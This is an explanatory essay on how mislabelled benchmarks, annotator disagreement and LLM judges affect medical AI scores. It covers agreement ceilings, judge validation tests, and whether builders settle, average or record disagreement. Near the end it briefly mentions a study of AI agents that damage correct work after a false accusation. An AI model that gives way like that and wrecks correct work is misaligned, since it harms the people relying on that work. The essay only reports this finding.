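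The loss is smaller when there are many possible answers, because a wrong answer then rarely matches a wrong label. A perfect model still can't score more than the share of correct labels. Humanity's Last Exam estimates that experts dispute about 15% of its answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and a model that scored much higher would probably be repeating some of the wrong answers.

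### Errors that the model shares

Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 100 labels are wrong. Model X gets 10 items wrong. Model Y gets two wrong, and both of those items are correctly labelled. The table shows how X's score depends on how many of its mistakes match a wrong label.

| X's mistakes that match a wrong label | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (expected by chance) | 82 | 88 |
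| 4 of 10 | 88 | 88 |
| 5 of 10 | 90 | 88 |
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 88 |

X overtakes Y once half of X's mistakes match the annotators'. This could easily happen, because models learn from the same textbooks and guidelines as professionals. For example, a translated stroke benchmark that keeps the Western dose of t-PA would reward models that know only that dose.

Wrong labels may also be more common for some models than for others. For *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese medical benchmark, two separate groups of physicians graded answers from the same 11 models to 250 cases, with 30 criteria per answer. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and the other had 45 physicians who were more senior. Macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.772, but ranged from 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's answers to 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's. These two values correspond to a Scott's pi of 0.67 and 0.41.

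The builders found that agreement was often low on answers that were plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. The chatbot's reply about chest pain is one such answer. The models are hard to compare because the number of physicians who graded each model's answers varied widely, from 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17 for Kimi K2.5 to 47 for DeepSeek V3.2. But if the builders' explanation is right, a model that leaves more implicit gets a less reliable score, and the formula for the measured gap fails because it assumes the same q for both models.

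### Is agreement between humans a ceiling?

A model can score higher than the rate at which two human annotators agree, although researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach. Borgohain and Mariathas, for example, write that physicians' disagreement on HealthBench sets "a structural ceiling on performance", which is wrong if the ceiling means the rate at which two physicians agree.

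Two annotators who are each right on 90% of items, with unrelated errors, agree on only 82%, because a mistake by either one can cause a disagreement. A perfect model matches each annotator on 90%, since it disagrees only when the annotator is wrong. A majority vote of three such annotators is right on 97% of items, so a perfect model would match it that often.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argued that agreement between annotators does not cap model performance in biomedical language processing. They cite a 2017 review by Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen, who found no evidence for such a cap and 20 systems that had exceeded it. The claim that the cap exists still kept appearing in journals and university lectures, so Richie and colleagues tested it with simulations.

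In the simplest simulation, two annotators labelled items partly at random, and a model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The model scored an F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one.

Richie and colleagues then varied the annotators' leniency, how randomly the annotators and the model chose, and how much of the relevant information the model had. The model exceeded the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Its lead grew when the annotators differed in leniency, because it learned a compromise between them. In the other eight combinations, the model lacked information that the annotators were using. The researchers acknowledge that these simulations are very simple, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about an upper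 limit.

Even when experts disagree without anyone being wrong, their disagreement limits how often a model can match them. Suppose 80% of physicians would label an item "met" and 20% "not met". Two physicians chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that answers "met" matches a random physician 80% of the time. The highest score a model can get comes from giving the majority's label on every item.

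On HealthBench, two physicians agree on about 78% of cases, which allows a rough estimate of the highest agreement a model could reach with a physician. If physicians were unanimous on some cases and evenly split on the rest, that limit would also be about 78%. If they split in the same proportion on every case, it would be about 87%. The true limit is probably in between, but most cases have only two labels, which is too few to estimate it more precisely.

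### What "as good as another physician" means

HealthBench used GPT-4.1 as the automatic judge and checked it against physicians' labels. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the judge's macro F1 was 0.709. When physicians were compared with one another, their macro F1 was between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The judge therefore agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would.

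This is good evidence that replacing one physician with the judge would not lower agreement, so it gives no reason to reject the judge's label if a single physician's would be acceptable. The evidence does not show that the labels are correct, because the judge and the physicians may make the same mistakes.

Matching a physician can also be a low standard. A macro F1 of 0.709 corresponds to a pi of 0.42. In the theme where physicians reached a macro F1 of 0.57, their pi was 0.14, so a judge could match them with labels little better than chance. The standard is lowest where physicians disagree most, which is also where a reliable judge would be most useful.

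Many physicians labelled the HealthBench answers, so the strict and lenient ones among them partly cancelled each other out. When a single automatic judge grades every answer, any bias it has affects the whole score. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, used Gemma-4-31B as its judge. Gemma agreed with HealthBench's physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another, with a macro F1 of 0.698 compared with 0.672.

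But when the builders scored gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench's consensus criteria, they got a result 6.4 points below the one OpenAI had published with GPT-4.1 as judge. On the full benchmark their score was higher than OpenAI's, even when the model used less reasoning, so no single correction would make the two judges match. The builders therefore compare models only under the same judge. The 6.4-point difference is as large as the measured gap between the two models in the first example, which were actually right 90% and 98% of the time.

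### Comparing a judge with a consensus

Many studies compare an automatic judge with the consensus of several experts. Comparing that result with the experts' agreement with one another makes the judge look better than it is, as in the study of empathic replies. A fair comparison also measures each expert against the consensus of the others.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) makes a fair comparison between physicians and automatic judges. Ten physicians independently labelled five models' answers to 200 medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. The table compares the physicians with three of the nine automatic judges.

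| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two physicians with each other, on average | 0.612 |
| One physician with the consensus of the other nine | 0.709 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the consensus | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with the consensus | 0.616 |
| Gemma 3 27B with the consensus | 0.558 |

With a physician baseline of 0.612, Gemini 3 Flash seems clearly better than a physician and GPT-5.4 Mini seems equal to one. If the baseline is 0.709 instead, Gemini 3 Flash is about equal to a physician and GPT-5.4 Mini is probably worse.

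Combining judges did not help. Philipp and colleagues tested majority votes from every combination of three, five or seven judges, and the best vote had a kappa of 0.695, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone. If the five judges in that vote had made unrelated errors, the vote would have matched the consensus on about 96% of answers, but no vote did better than Gemini 3 Flash's 88%. The judges probably shared many errors, and some of the consensus labels may be wrong.

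Despite high agreement, four of five judges rated answers from their own model 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. This could happen without favouritism, because a model that gives a wrong answer after learning a wrong fact will probably accept the same answer when it grades. Whatever the cause, the difference would distort a ranking that included the judge's own model.

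The judges also rarely abstained. Physicians could abstain when a question was outside their expertise, and the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.5% of answers overall, and two of the strongest never did. The kappas exclude abstentions, so a judge's kappa is not lowered for judging an answer when a physician would have abstained.

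For VERA-MH, the suicide-risk benchmark, Bentley and colleagues report an alpha of 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus, which was the rating that at least two of the three clinicians gave. The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77, but agreement between individuals tends to be lower than agreement with a consensus. A single clinician matched the consensus in about 91% of cases, which is roughly an alpha of 0.88. This is too generous to the clinicians, because each one's own rating counts towards the consensus. The fair figure to compare with the judge's 0.81 is therefore somewhere between 0.77 and 0.88, so the judge is probably about as good as one of these clinicians.

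The judge also filled in the same 30-item form as the clinicians, and that form settles many difficult points in advance. An earlier judge did much worse, giving the top rating, "best practice", 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025). *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to narrower questions and a fixed path through them. Later changes to the form could shift the judge's ratings again, and Bentley and colleagues say updated versions need their own validation.

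Whether an automatic judge is accepted also depends on the acceptance rule. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians grade 159 answers and scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements. That comparison is fair, but the study accepted a judge if its macro F1 reached the physicians' lower quartile or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. With three physicians, the lower quartile is close to the lowest score. Smaller studies also have wider confidence intervals, so a judge could pass because the study was too small to show that it was worse than the physicians.

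### Strict judges, lenient judges and the choice of humans

*ClinConsensus* shows how much a judge's strictness can change a score. Its main judge, GPT-5.1, marked 36.9% of criteria "met", while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. An answer earns no credit if it meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria, and 1/21 of full credit for each criterion from the tenth onwards. If the judge rejects four criteria that physicians would accept, the share of criteria met falls by 13 points, but the answer's credit falls by 19 points if it still meets at least 10.

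The builders set the threshold at 10 criteria because physicians' written answers met 10.2 on average. The threshold is harder for models to reach than it was for physicians, because GPT-5.1 grades the models and is stricter than the other physicians who graded those answers.

The builders also trained the small model Qwen3-8B on physicians' labels. Its macro F1 against the two groups was 0.844 and 0.808, compared with 0.779 and 0.738 for GPT-5.1. Both of Qwen3-8B's scores exceed the 0.772 average between the groups, so it did pass the supposed ceiling. The test used answers from models that were not in the training data, but the cases and criteria seem to have been the same, which probably raised its scores. On the full benchmark, the two judges agreed on only two of the top three models and four of the top five.

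*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* compared four automatic judges with three experts trained in psychiatry on 10,000 replies. The judges gave systematically higher ratings than the experts. They were reliable on how much guidance and information a reply gave, less precise on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on safety and relevance. These results use each model's average rating over 1,000 conversations, so a judge could rank the models as the experts do and still grade many individual replies wrongly.

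An automatic judge can also agree with one group of people but not another. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers, with and without an instruction to act as an expert.

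| Comparison | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists and the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists and the judge acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people and the judge | 80% | 80% |

All the figures for the judge are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each counted matches on 25 questions. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert changed the result by one question in each field. The comparison with lay people is more informative, because the judge agreed with them more often than with the specialists. The specialists' comments suggest this was because the judge overlooked harmful or outdated advice that they objected to, and tended to treat longer answers as clearer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. But anyone who validated this judge against lay people alone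 would have been too confident in it.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons gives a definite answer to whether a judge can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that does:

1. At least three annotators independently label the same items, and the judge labels them too. The researchers suggest 50 to 100 items.
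2. The researcher leaves out one annotator. For each item, they calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the absent annotator.
3. The judge earns a point for an item if its share is at least as high as the absent annotator's. The annotator earns a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's, so a tie gives a point to both.
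4. A paired t-test compares the two rates of points. The judge wins if its rate is significantly above the annotator's rate minus a margin, ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose physicians A, B and C label 100 items, and the researcher leaves out A. The judge and A give the same label on 80 items, and B and C split on six of the other 20, so 86 items are ties. On the remaining 14, B and C both agree with the judge on five and with A on nine. Counting ties for both, the judge's rate is 0.91 and A's is 0.95. A was closer to the other physicians, but the judge still wins easily if ε is 0.2. If ε is 0.1, the result is not quite significant, so the judge doesn't win.

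The margin (ε) represents the money and effort that the judge saves. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost the most. This makes the test most lenient in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can also do the most harm, though the researchers list the seriousness of mistakes among the reasons to choose another value. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly none did when it was below 0.05, so readers need to know the margin to interpret a pass.

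The prevalence problem also affects this test. In one dataset of summaries, human annotators gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral's small model was the only one whose scores were similarly lopsided, and its measured advantage over the annotators was far higher than that of stronger models, which gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rare labels in such cases.

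The test's most important assumption is that the remaining human annotators' labels can substitute for correct labels, which it doesn't have. The researchers therefore recommend using experts. They also prove that, by the test's measure for labels, the best possible judge always gives the annotators' majority label.

In the earlier example, physicians share a wrong view on 15 items in 100 and slip on 2% of items at random. A judge that labelled every item correctly would score about 12 points lower than each physician. A judge that always repeated the physicians' shared view would score about two points higher than each physician, despite getting 15 items wrong.

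A pass also applies only to the kind of annotators who took part. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) runs the test on a judge of question answering, with three graduate students in language technology as the annotators. They could discard questions they felt unable to evaluate, so a pass would cover only the questions they kept. It would show that the judge could replace such a student, but not that it could replace a specialist in the subject of the questions.

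Researchers can also try many judges and report the best. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of student work in economics and medicine. For 90 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations did. With about 56 combinations per criterion, some could pass by luck. The paper presents the results from the best combinations as an upper bound. Choosing the combination on some of the items and testing it on the rest would give a fairer estimate.

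### A test for annotators who label different items

The original test needs the same annotators to label every item, which busy specialists seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly samples items at random, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label to form a mixed panel. The judge passes if the mixed panel's disagreement (1 − alpha) is reliably within a set margin, by default 10%, above the human panel's. For example, the mixed panel needs an alpha of about 0.67 when the human alpha is 0.70, and about 0.12 when the human alpha is 0.20.

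Across 20 datasets, the judges passed in 71 of 201 cases, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues chose the best prompt for each judge. They consider the test meaningful only when the human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement for a judge to preserve. The ratings of 360 chatbot answers by three psychiatrists, with a pooled alpha of 0.15, fall below this threshold. Most of HealthBench would not qualify either, because the test needs at least three labels per item and most HealthBench items have two.

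Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, because the test draws labels from the whole pool. If a panel had eight American physicians and two Japanese ones, a judge that always followed American practice could pass. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires recording the annotators' backgrounds and collecting at least three labels per item from each group.

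### When models are better than their annotators

All of these tests use human labels as the standard, which is harder to justify if models outperform the humans. OpenAI reported a sign of this when it released HealthBench in 2025. Physicians who saw answers from older models could write better ones, but could not improve on the newest models' answers.

*ClinConsensus* reports a similar result. The physicians' written answers met 34% of the criteria, while 11 models met 40% to 52%, even though a stricter judge graded the models. The builders had also removed the cases on which three leading models did best, which should have lowered the models' scores.

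These comparisons measure how many items on a checklist an answer covers, which favours long and thorough answers. A physician might leave out an item because the patient doesn't need it, or for lack of time. The comparisons also test writing answers, and recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one, so physicians who can't improve a model's answer may still be able to judge whether it meets a criterion.

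If models become more accurate than the labels, most of their apparent errors will be errors in the labels. The table is for a task with two possible labels, where 90% of the assigned labels are correct and the labeling errors are unrelated to the model's errors.

| Model's true accuracy | Measured score | Share of apparent errors that are label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 21% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
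| 98% | 88.4% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

Tseng and colleagues treated their models' errors as a gap between models and experts, but some of those errors may reflect unreliable labels. Their single models averaged between 64% and 69% across five datasets. On CODA-19, a set of biomedical abstracts, the best model in their main comparison scored 79.5%. In an earlier study using the same labelling scheme, a careful annotator without biomedical training matched a pathologist's labels on 85.9% of pieces of text. If that is about as well as a careful person can do, the model was about 6 points below the achievable score, rather than 20.

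Experts can still correct the labels efficiently by checking only the items where a strong model disagrees with the label. With 1,000 items and 100 wrong labels, a model that is right 98% of the time would disagree with 116 labels, and 98 of those would be wrong. The experts would find nearly all the errors by checking about an eighth of the items. However, this only works if the model's errors are unrelated to the annotators'. If the model had learned half of the annotators' mistakes, the experts would miss about 50 wrong labels.

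## Should a benchmark settle expert disagreement or record it?

If the experts who recheck a label still disagree, the benchmark's builders must decide how to grade models on that item. They can settle the disagreement through discussion or a senior expert's ruling, so that the item has one label. They can average the labels so that individual annotators' errors cancel out. Or they can record the disagreement by publishing every label and scoring models against the whole spread of expert opinion.

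Whether a benchmark settles expert disagreement or records it can greatly change a score. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections and divided the answers into sections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked the sections they thought contained factual errors, as did GPT-5, acting as an automatic judge. The annotators were unanimous on 1,339 sections, but they marked only six of those as containing an error. Against these unanimous labels, the judge's F1 was 0.04.

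Medical experts then ruled on sections where the annotators had disagreed with one another or with the judge. The same verdicts scored 0.80 against the resulting labels, and 0.85 when fact-checkers made the rulings instead. The selection process caused some of this rise, because the judge's own flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. Fresh runs of the judge, which had not influenced the selection, scored lower.

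### Settling it

Settling a disagreement makes sense when an annotator has missed something, or when two annotators have read a criterion differently. Chen and colleagues published a workflow for this with their Thomson models. A language model drafts the guideline, a person revises it against a list of eight recurring flaws, such as unclear rating scales, and the language model then checks for any that remain. The experts then revise the guideline again in a calibration session.

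The annotators label the full set only after that, still independently. The project team calculates agreement and sends back only the disputed items, which saves the annotators' expensive time. The team uses the reconciled labels as the reference labels, and uses the patterns of disagreement to revise the guideline and the automatic judge's criteria.

Chen and colleagues call skipping calibration the most common cause of low agreement. They recommend the workflow based on their experience and don't compare agreement with and without it. Like other adjudication, the workflow leaves unanimous items unchecked.

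Calibration can leave some items without a verdict. According to *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating online content, the purpose is not to force agreement on ambiguous cases. Its annotators can treat a case as underdetermined, and they flag cases that would require guessing about a user's history or intent. Under a similar rule, a physician could reply that the chest-pain label depends on the patient's age.

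### What discussion resolves

In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) measured how many disagreements discussion can resolve. Thirty-six sleep experts, in panels of three, sorted 30-second windows of overnight recordings into five sleep stages. All three panel members agreed immediately on 5,806 of the 10,349 windows. For the other 4,543, each expert in turn saw the others' labels and reasons, chose a label again, and cited at least one rule from the standard guideline.

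After each expert made one such pass, the panels agreed on another 2,876 windows. The remaining 1,667, 37% of the disputed windows, stayed unresolved. Discussion raised full agreement from 56% to 84%.

The experts communicated in writing and under pseudonyms. In earlier trials, held in person and by video, the most dominant or apparently most experienced people had swayed the discussion. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021) raises the same worry about "vocal leaders" on panels that read medical images, and reports that how a panel resolves its differences matters.

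Experts who had scaled the signal differently on their screens disagreed more at first, but their disagreements were no harder to resolve through discussion than others. Disagreements about windows in which the dominant frequency kept changing were more likely to stay unresolved, probably because such a window can contain parts of two stages and the experts had to choose one.

Panels with mixed levels of experience also left more cases unresolved. This is weak evidence about background, because there were only 12 panels, each with a different patient, and a difficult recording could have the same effect. The strongest predictor of an unresolved case was whether the experts cited different features of the signal, such as slow waves. This is partly a result of the guideline, which ties features to stages, so experts who insist on different stages usually have to cite different features.

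A resolved case may still be labeled incorrectly, since a two-to-one split is resolved once the dissenter gives way, and the study had no independent record of the true sleep stage. But the revisions were large enough to matter to patients. The share of sleep classified as REM, which can affect treatment, changed by between −7.5 and +1.4 percentage points.

Benchmark builders can also prevent some disagreements by writing better questions. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked information as when it contained no uncertainty. If adding the missing information removed that difference, the disagreement rate across all 8,526 cases compared would fall from about 19% to 13%.

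Rewriting a few bad criteria would probably achieve less. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which criterion physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether they disagreed. The disagreements are therefore not concentrated in a few criteria, although all 34 could be vaguer than necessary.

Discussion and clearer wording don't help when experts understand the criterion and each other but still want different things from an answer. Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication would have required one of their three psychiatrists to abandon a defensible clinical view, and that agreement after longer calibration might only measure conformity. If a split is about values, an adjudicator's ruling is a policy choice, and readers who see only the final label can't tell that anyone made it.

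### Averaging it

Averaging experts' labels doesn't require them to meet, and no single expert makes the final decision. It also works well when their errors are independent. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study in which automatically pooling several doctors' separate opinions produced better diagnoses than individual doctors.

The gain is easy to calculate. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a value that belongs to the answer and a deviation that belongs to the annotator. The values have variance V and the deviations have variance D. The ICC for one annotator is then

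r = V / (V + D)

Averaging the ratings of k annotators leaves V unchanged and divides D by k, provided that the deviations are unrelated. The reliability of the average is therefore V / (V + D/k). Dividing the top and bottom by V + D turns this into r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. For the psychiatrists, the pooled ICC for one annotator was 0.269. With three annotators, the formula gives 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525, the figure Jafari and colleagues report. The table applies the formula to other panel sizes. The HealthBench column starts from the rough estimate of 0.36 for agreement between its physicians.

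| Annotators averaged | Psychiatrists, all factors | Psychiatrists, boundaries only | HealthBench physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Number needed for 0.80 | 11 | 42 | 8 |

Most HealthBench cases have two physicians, so the reliability of their average label is well below the conventional standard of 0.80. If a benchmark grades models against averages, its builders should report the reliability of the average as well as that of a single annotator. James makes a similar point, citing work by Ka Wong and Praveen Paritosh.

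The formula shows how closely a second panel of the same kind would reproduce the average, but not whether the average is right. It counts any mistake that all the annotators share as part of the answer's value, so a larger panel reproduces the mistake more consistently.

A stable average can also blend standards that nobody would combine. On boundaries, psychiatrist C gave a 2 to nearly every answer that psychiatrist A gave a 4. Suppose a panel has eight psychiatrists who share A's standard and two who share C's. Its average for such an answer is 3.6. With the proportions reversed, the average is 2.4. If the builders recruited a hundred psychiatrists in either proportion, the average would hardly change from one panel to the next, but the 1.2-point gap would remain because it depends on whom they invited. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which errors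 a system will make.

### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

A weighted average gives more influence to annotators who seem more accurate. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It first treats the majority label as provisionally true and counts how often each annotator departs from it, separately for each label. It then recalculates the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to annotators with fewer errors, and repeats the two steps until the figures stop changing.

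Suppose the method estimates that physician A is right on 95% of items, and physicians B and C on 70% each. A marks an item "not met" and the other two mark it "met". If both labels are equally common, the relative probability that A is right and the others are wrong is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.086. The relative probability of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.025. A therefore has about a 78% chance of being right, so the method labels the item "not met" despite the majority.

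Estimating each annotator's error rate is useful when some annotators are careless. But an error rate can only be defined against a true label, so the method assumes that every item has exactly one. It also assumes that annotators make their errors independently.

Suppose seven of ten physicians consistently accept advice to phone a doctor the same evening, and three consistently insist on the emergency department. The method would rate the three as less accurate and assign near certainty to the majority's label. It would also give the three less weight on every other item, including those where they were right and the majority was wrong.

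### Recording it

Recording disagreement preserves information about an item that qualified people label differently. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the assumption that each item has a single true label, and traced disagreement to ambiguous content, incomplete guidelines and differences between annotators. Valerio Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that evaluation should model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus, and Barbara Plank wrote in 2022 that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity. Federico Cabitza and colleagues (2023) call the approach perspectivist. Most of this literature concerns subjective tasks such as labelling toxic comments, and its application to medicine and law is newer.

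The builders keep every label with a code for the annotator who gave it. They can then grade an answer by the share of experts who accept it, or publish a separate score for each group of experts. They can also test whether an automatic judge predicts that share or each annotator's own label.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, measured how far a model's prediction was from each person's own rating, and then averaged the errors within demographic groups. In one of their five datasets, 123 people rated each of 350 items for safety.

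Their model takes annotators' age, race and other characteristics into account. It did especially well on datasets with strong disagreement, but worse on the safety data, where those characteristics predicted little. Scoring groups separately is therefore useful only if the groups label differently, and the same would apply to medical specialties.

Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical outlook before rating, so that a benchmark can index the ratings by outlook. They would still average the ratings on factors where reliability is adequate.

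Few expert benchmarks have enough labels per item to show how expert opinion is distributed. If 80% of physicians would mark an item "met", two physicians will both do so 64% of the time, and the item will look unanimous. Even with ten physicians, the estimated share who would mark it "met" has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Scores for whole groups need fewer labels per item, because chance differences average out over hundreds of items.

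### When an expert is simply wrong

Some experts make mistakes, and a benchmark that records every label could present those mistakes as opinions. In Cecil and Freedman's data, individual first annotators marked only 21% of the errors in the reference adjudicated by medical experts, though 87% of the sections they marked were errors. Most of their disagreement with the adjudicators therefore came from errors they had overlooked. For a typical error, the distribution of first labels would show that most annotators found nothing wrong, and a chatbot that made the error would get most of the credit.

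Builders can reduce this problem by letting annotators reconsider their labels before treating them as opinions. Annotators would first label alone, then read each other's reasons and evidence, shown under pseudonyms, and confirm or change their labels. The benchmark would keep both versions. In the sleep study, this would leave 1,667 windows in lasting disagreement instead of 4,543.

A label that remains after this step can still be wrong. If it contradicts a fact, such as the standard dose of a drug in the patient's country, the builders should mark it as wrong no matter how many experts agree with it. Views about how firmly a chatbot should urge someone to see a doctor are different, because evidence can't refute them in the same way.

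Reconsideration is also imperfect. When two medical experts adjudicated the same section, they disagreed in 22 of 114 cases (19%), and two fact-checkers disagreed in 66 of 203 (33%). The adjudicators also read comments from the annotators and the automatic judge, and some medical experts who had seen no error at first then changed their minds. They may have learned something, or a confident comment may have misled them.

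### One answer under each practice

In the chest-pain example, the chatbot recommends the emergency department only if the pain gets worse. Suppose the criterion on seeking emergency care is worth 10 points. Five emergency physicians all label it "not met", but four of five general practitioners label it "met".

| Practice | What the builders do | Points for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | A senior emergency physician rules that a conditional referral does not count | 0 |
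| Average | Award points for the share of physicians who said "met", 4 out of 10 | 4 |
| Record | Publish a score for each specialty | 0 from emergency physicians, 8 from general practitioners |

If a general practitioner had adjudicated, the settled grade could have been 10. Suppose a second chatbot tells the patient to call an ambulance immediately, and every physician labels its answer "met". Its lead over the first chatbot is 10 points if the builders settle the disagreement and 6 if they average it. If they record it, the lead is 10 points using one specialty's labels and 2 using the other's.

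There is a good case for settling on the strict standard for this criterion, because a missed heart attack can't be undone. The builders should then say that they chose this standard and that most of the general practitioners they asked would not have chosen it.

### What a benchmark should report

If a benchmark's builders publish the raw labels, readers who prefer another way of handling disagreement can apply it themselves. The table lists what they would need to do so.

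| What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Annotators' specialty, experience, language and country, and how the builders recruited them | Judge whether the panel shares an employer or a school of thought |
| Every label, with a code for the annotator | Calculate other agreement scores, or average instead of settling |
| Agreement on the first independent labels, with a confidence interval | Separate the experts' own agreement from the effect of discussion |
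| Items and annotators dropped, and the rule for dropping them | See whether the difficult cases are missing |
| Repeat labels from the same annotator | Separate passing lapses from lasting differences |

Past practice falls well short of this. James reports that Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 publications and found that many dataset papers give kappa-type scores without accounting for lopsided labels, sample size or annotators' expertise. Kunilovskaya and colleagues later checked and found few descriptions of annotators' training. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found most major papers on training models from human feedback gave no agreement statistics in their methods.

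Some recent projects do better on particular points. *ShiJianBench* reports agreement between its two main annotators before adjudication. *RuleSafe-VL* leaves calibration examples out of its agreement scores because the annotators have already discussed them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, includes a protocol for checking labels on 60 cases. Under this protocol, the researchers fix the definitions before sampling, two experts label independently, and a third resolves disagreements after reading both experts' reasons. The researchers must also keep the independent labels and the adjudication record.

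Benchmark papers should be equally open about their rules for dropping items. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tests AI on questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. It excludes a question if both annotators abstain, or if the adjudicating senior haematologist does. That is reasonable, but it probably removes some of the hardest questions, so readers need to know how many were excluded. The study also sorts disagreements by type, separating slips that would not alter a clinical decision from conclusions that would change the patient's care.

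Few benchmarks have experts label the same cases twice, but repeat labels help to show whether a benchmark should settle disagreement or record it. Two HealthBench physicians agree on about 78% of cases. If physicians who labeled the same cases again some weeks later also matched their own earlier labels 78% of the time, their disagreement would come from momentary lapses, and averaging their labels would lose nothing. If they matched themselves 98% of the time, nearly all of the disagreement would be between people who hold their positions consistently, and an average would hide it.
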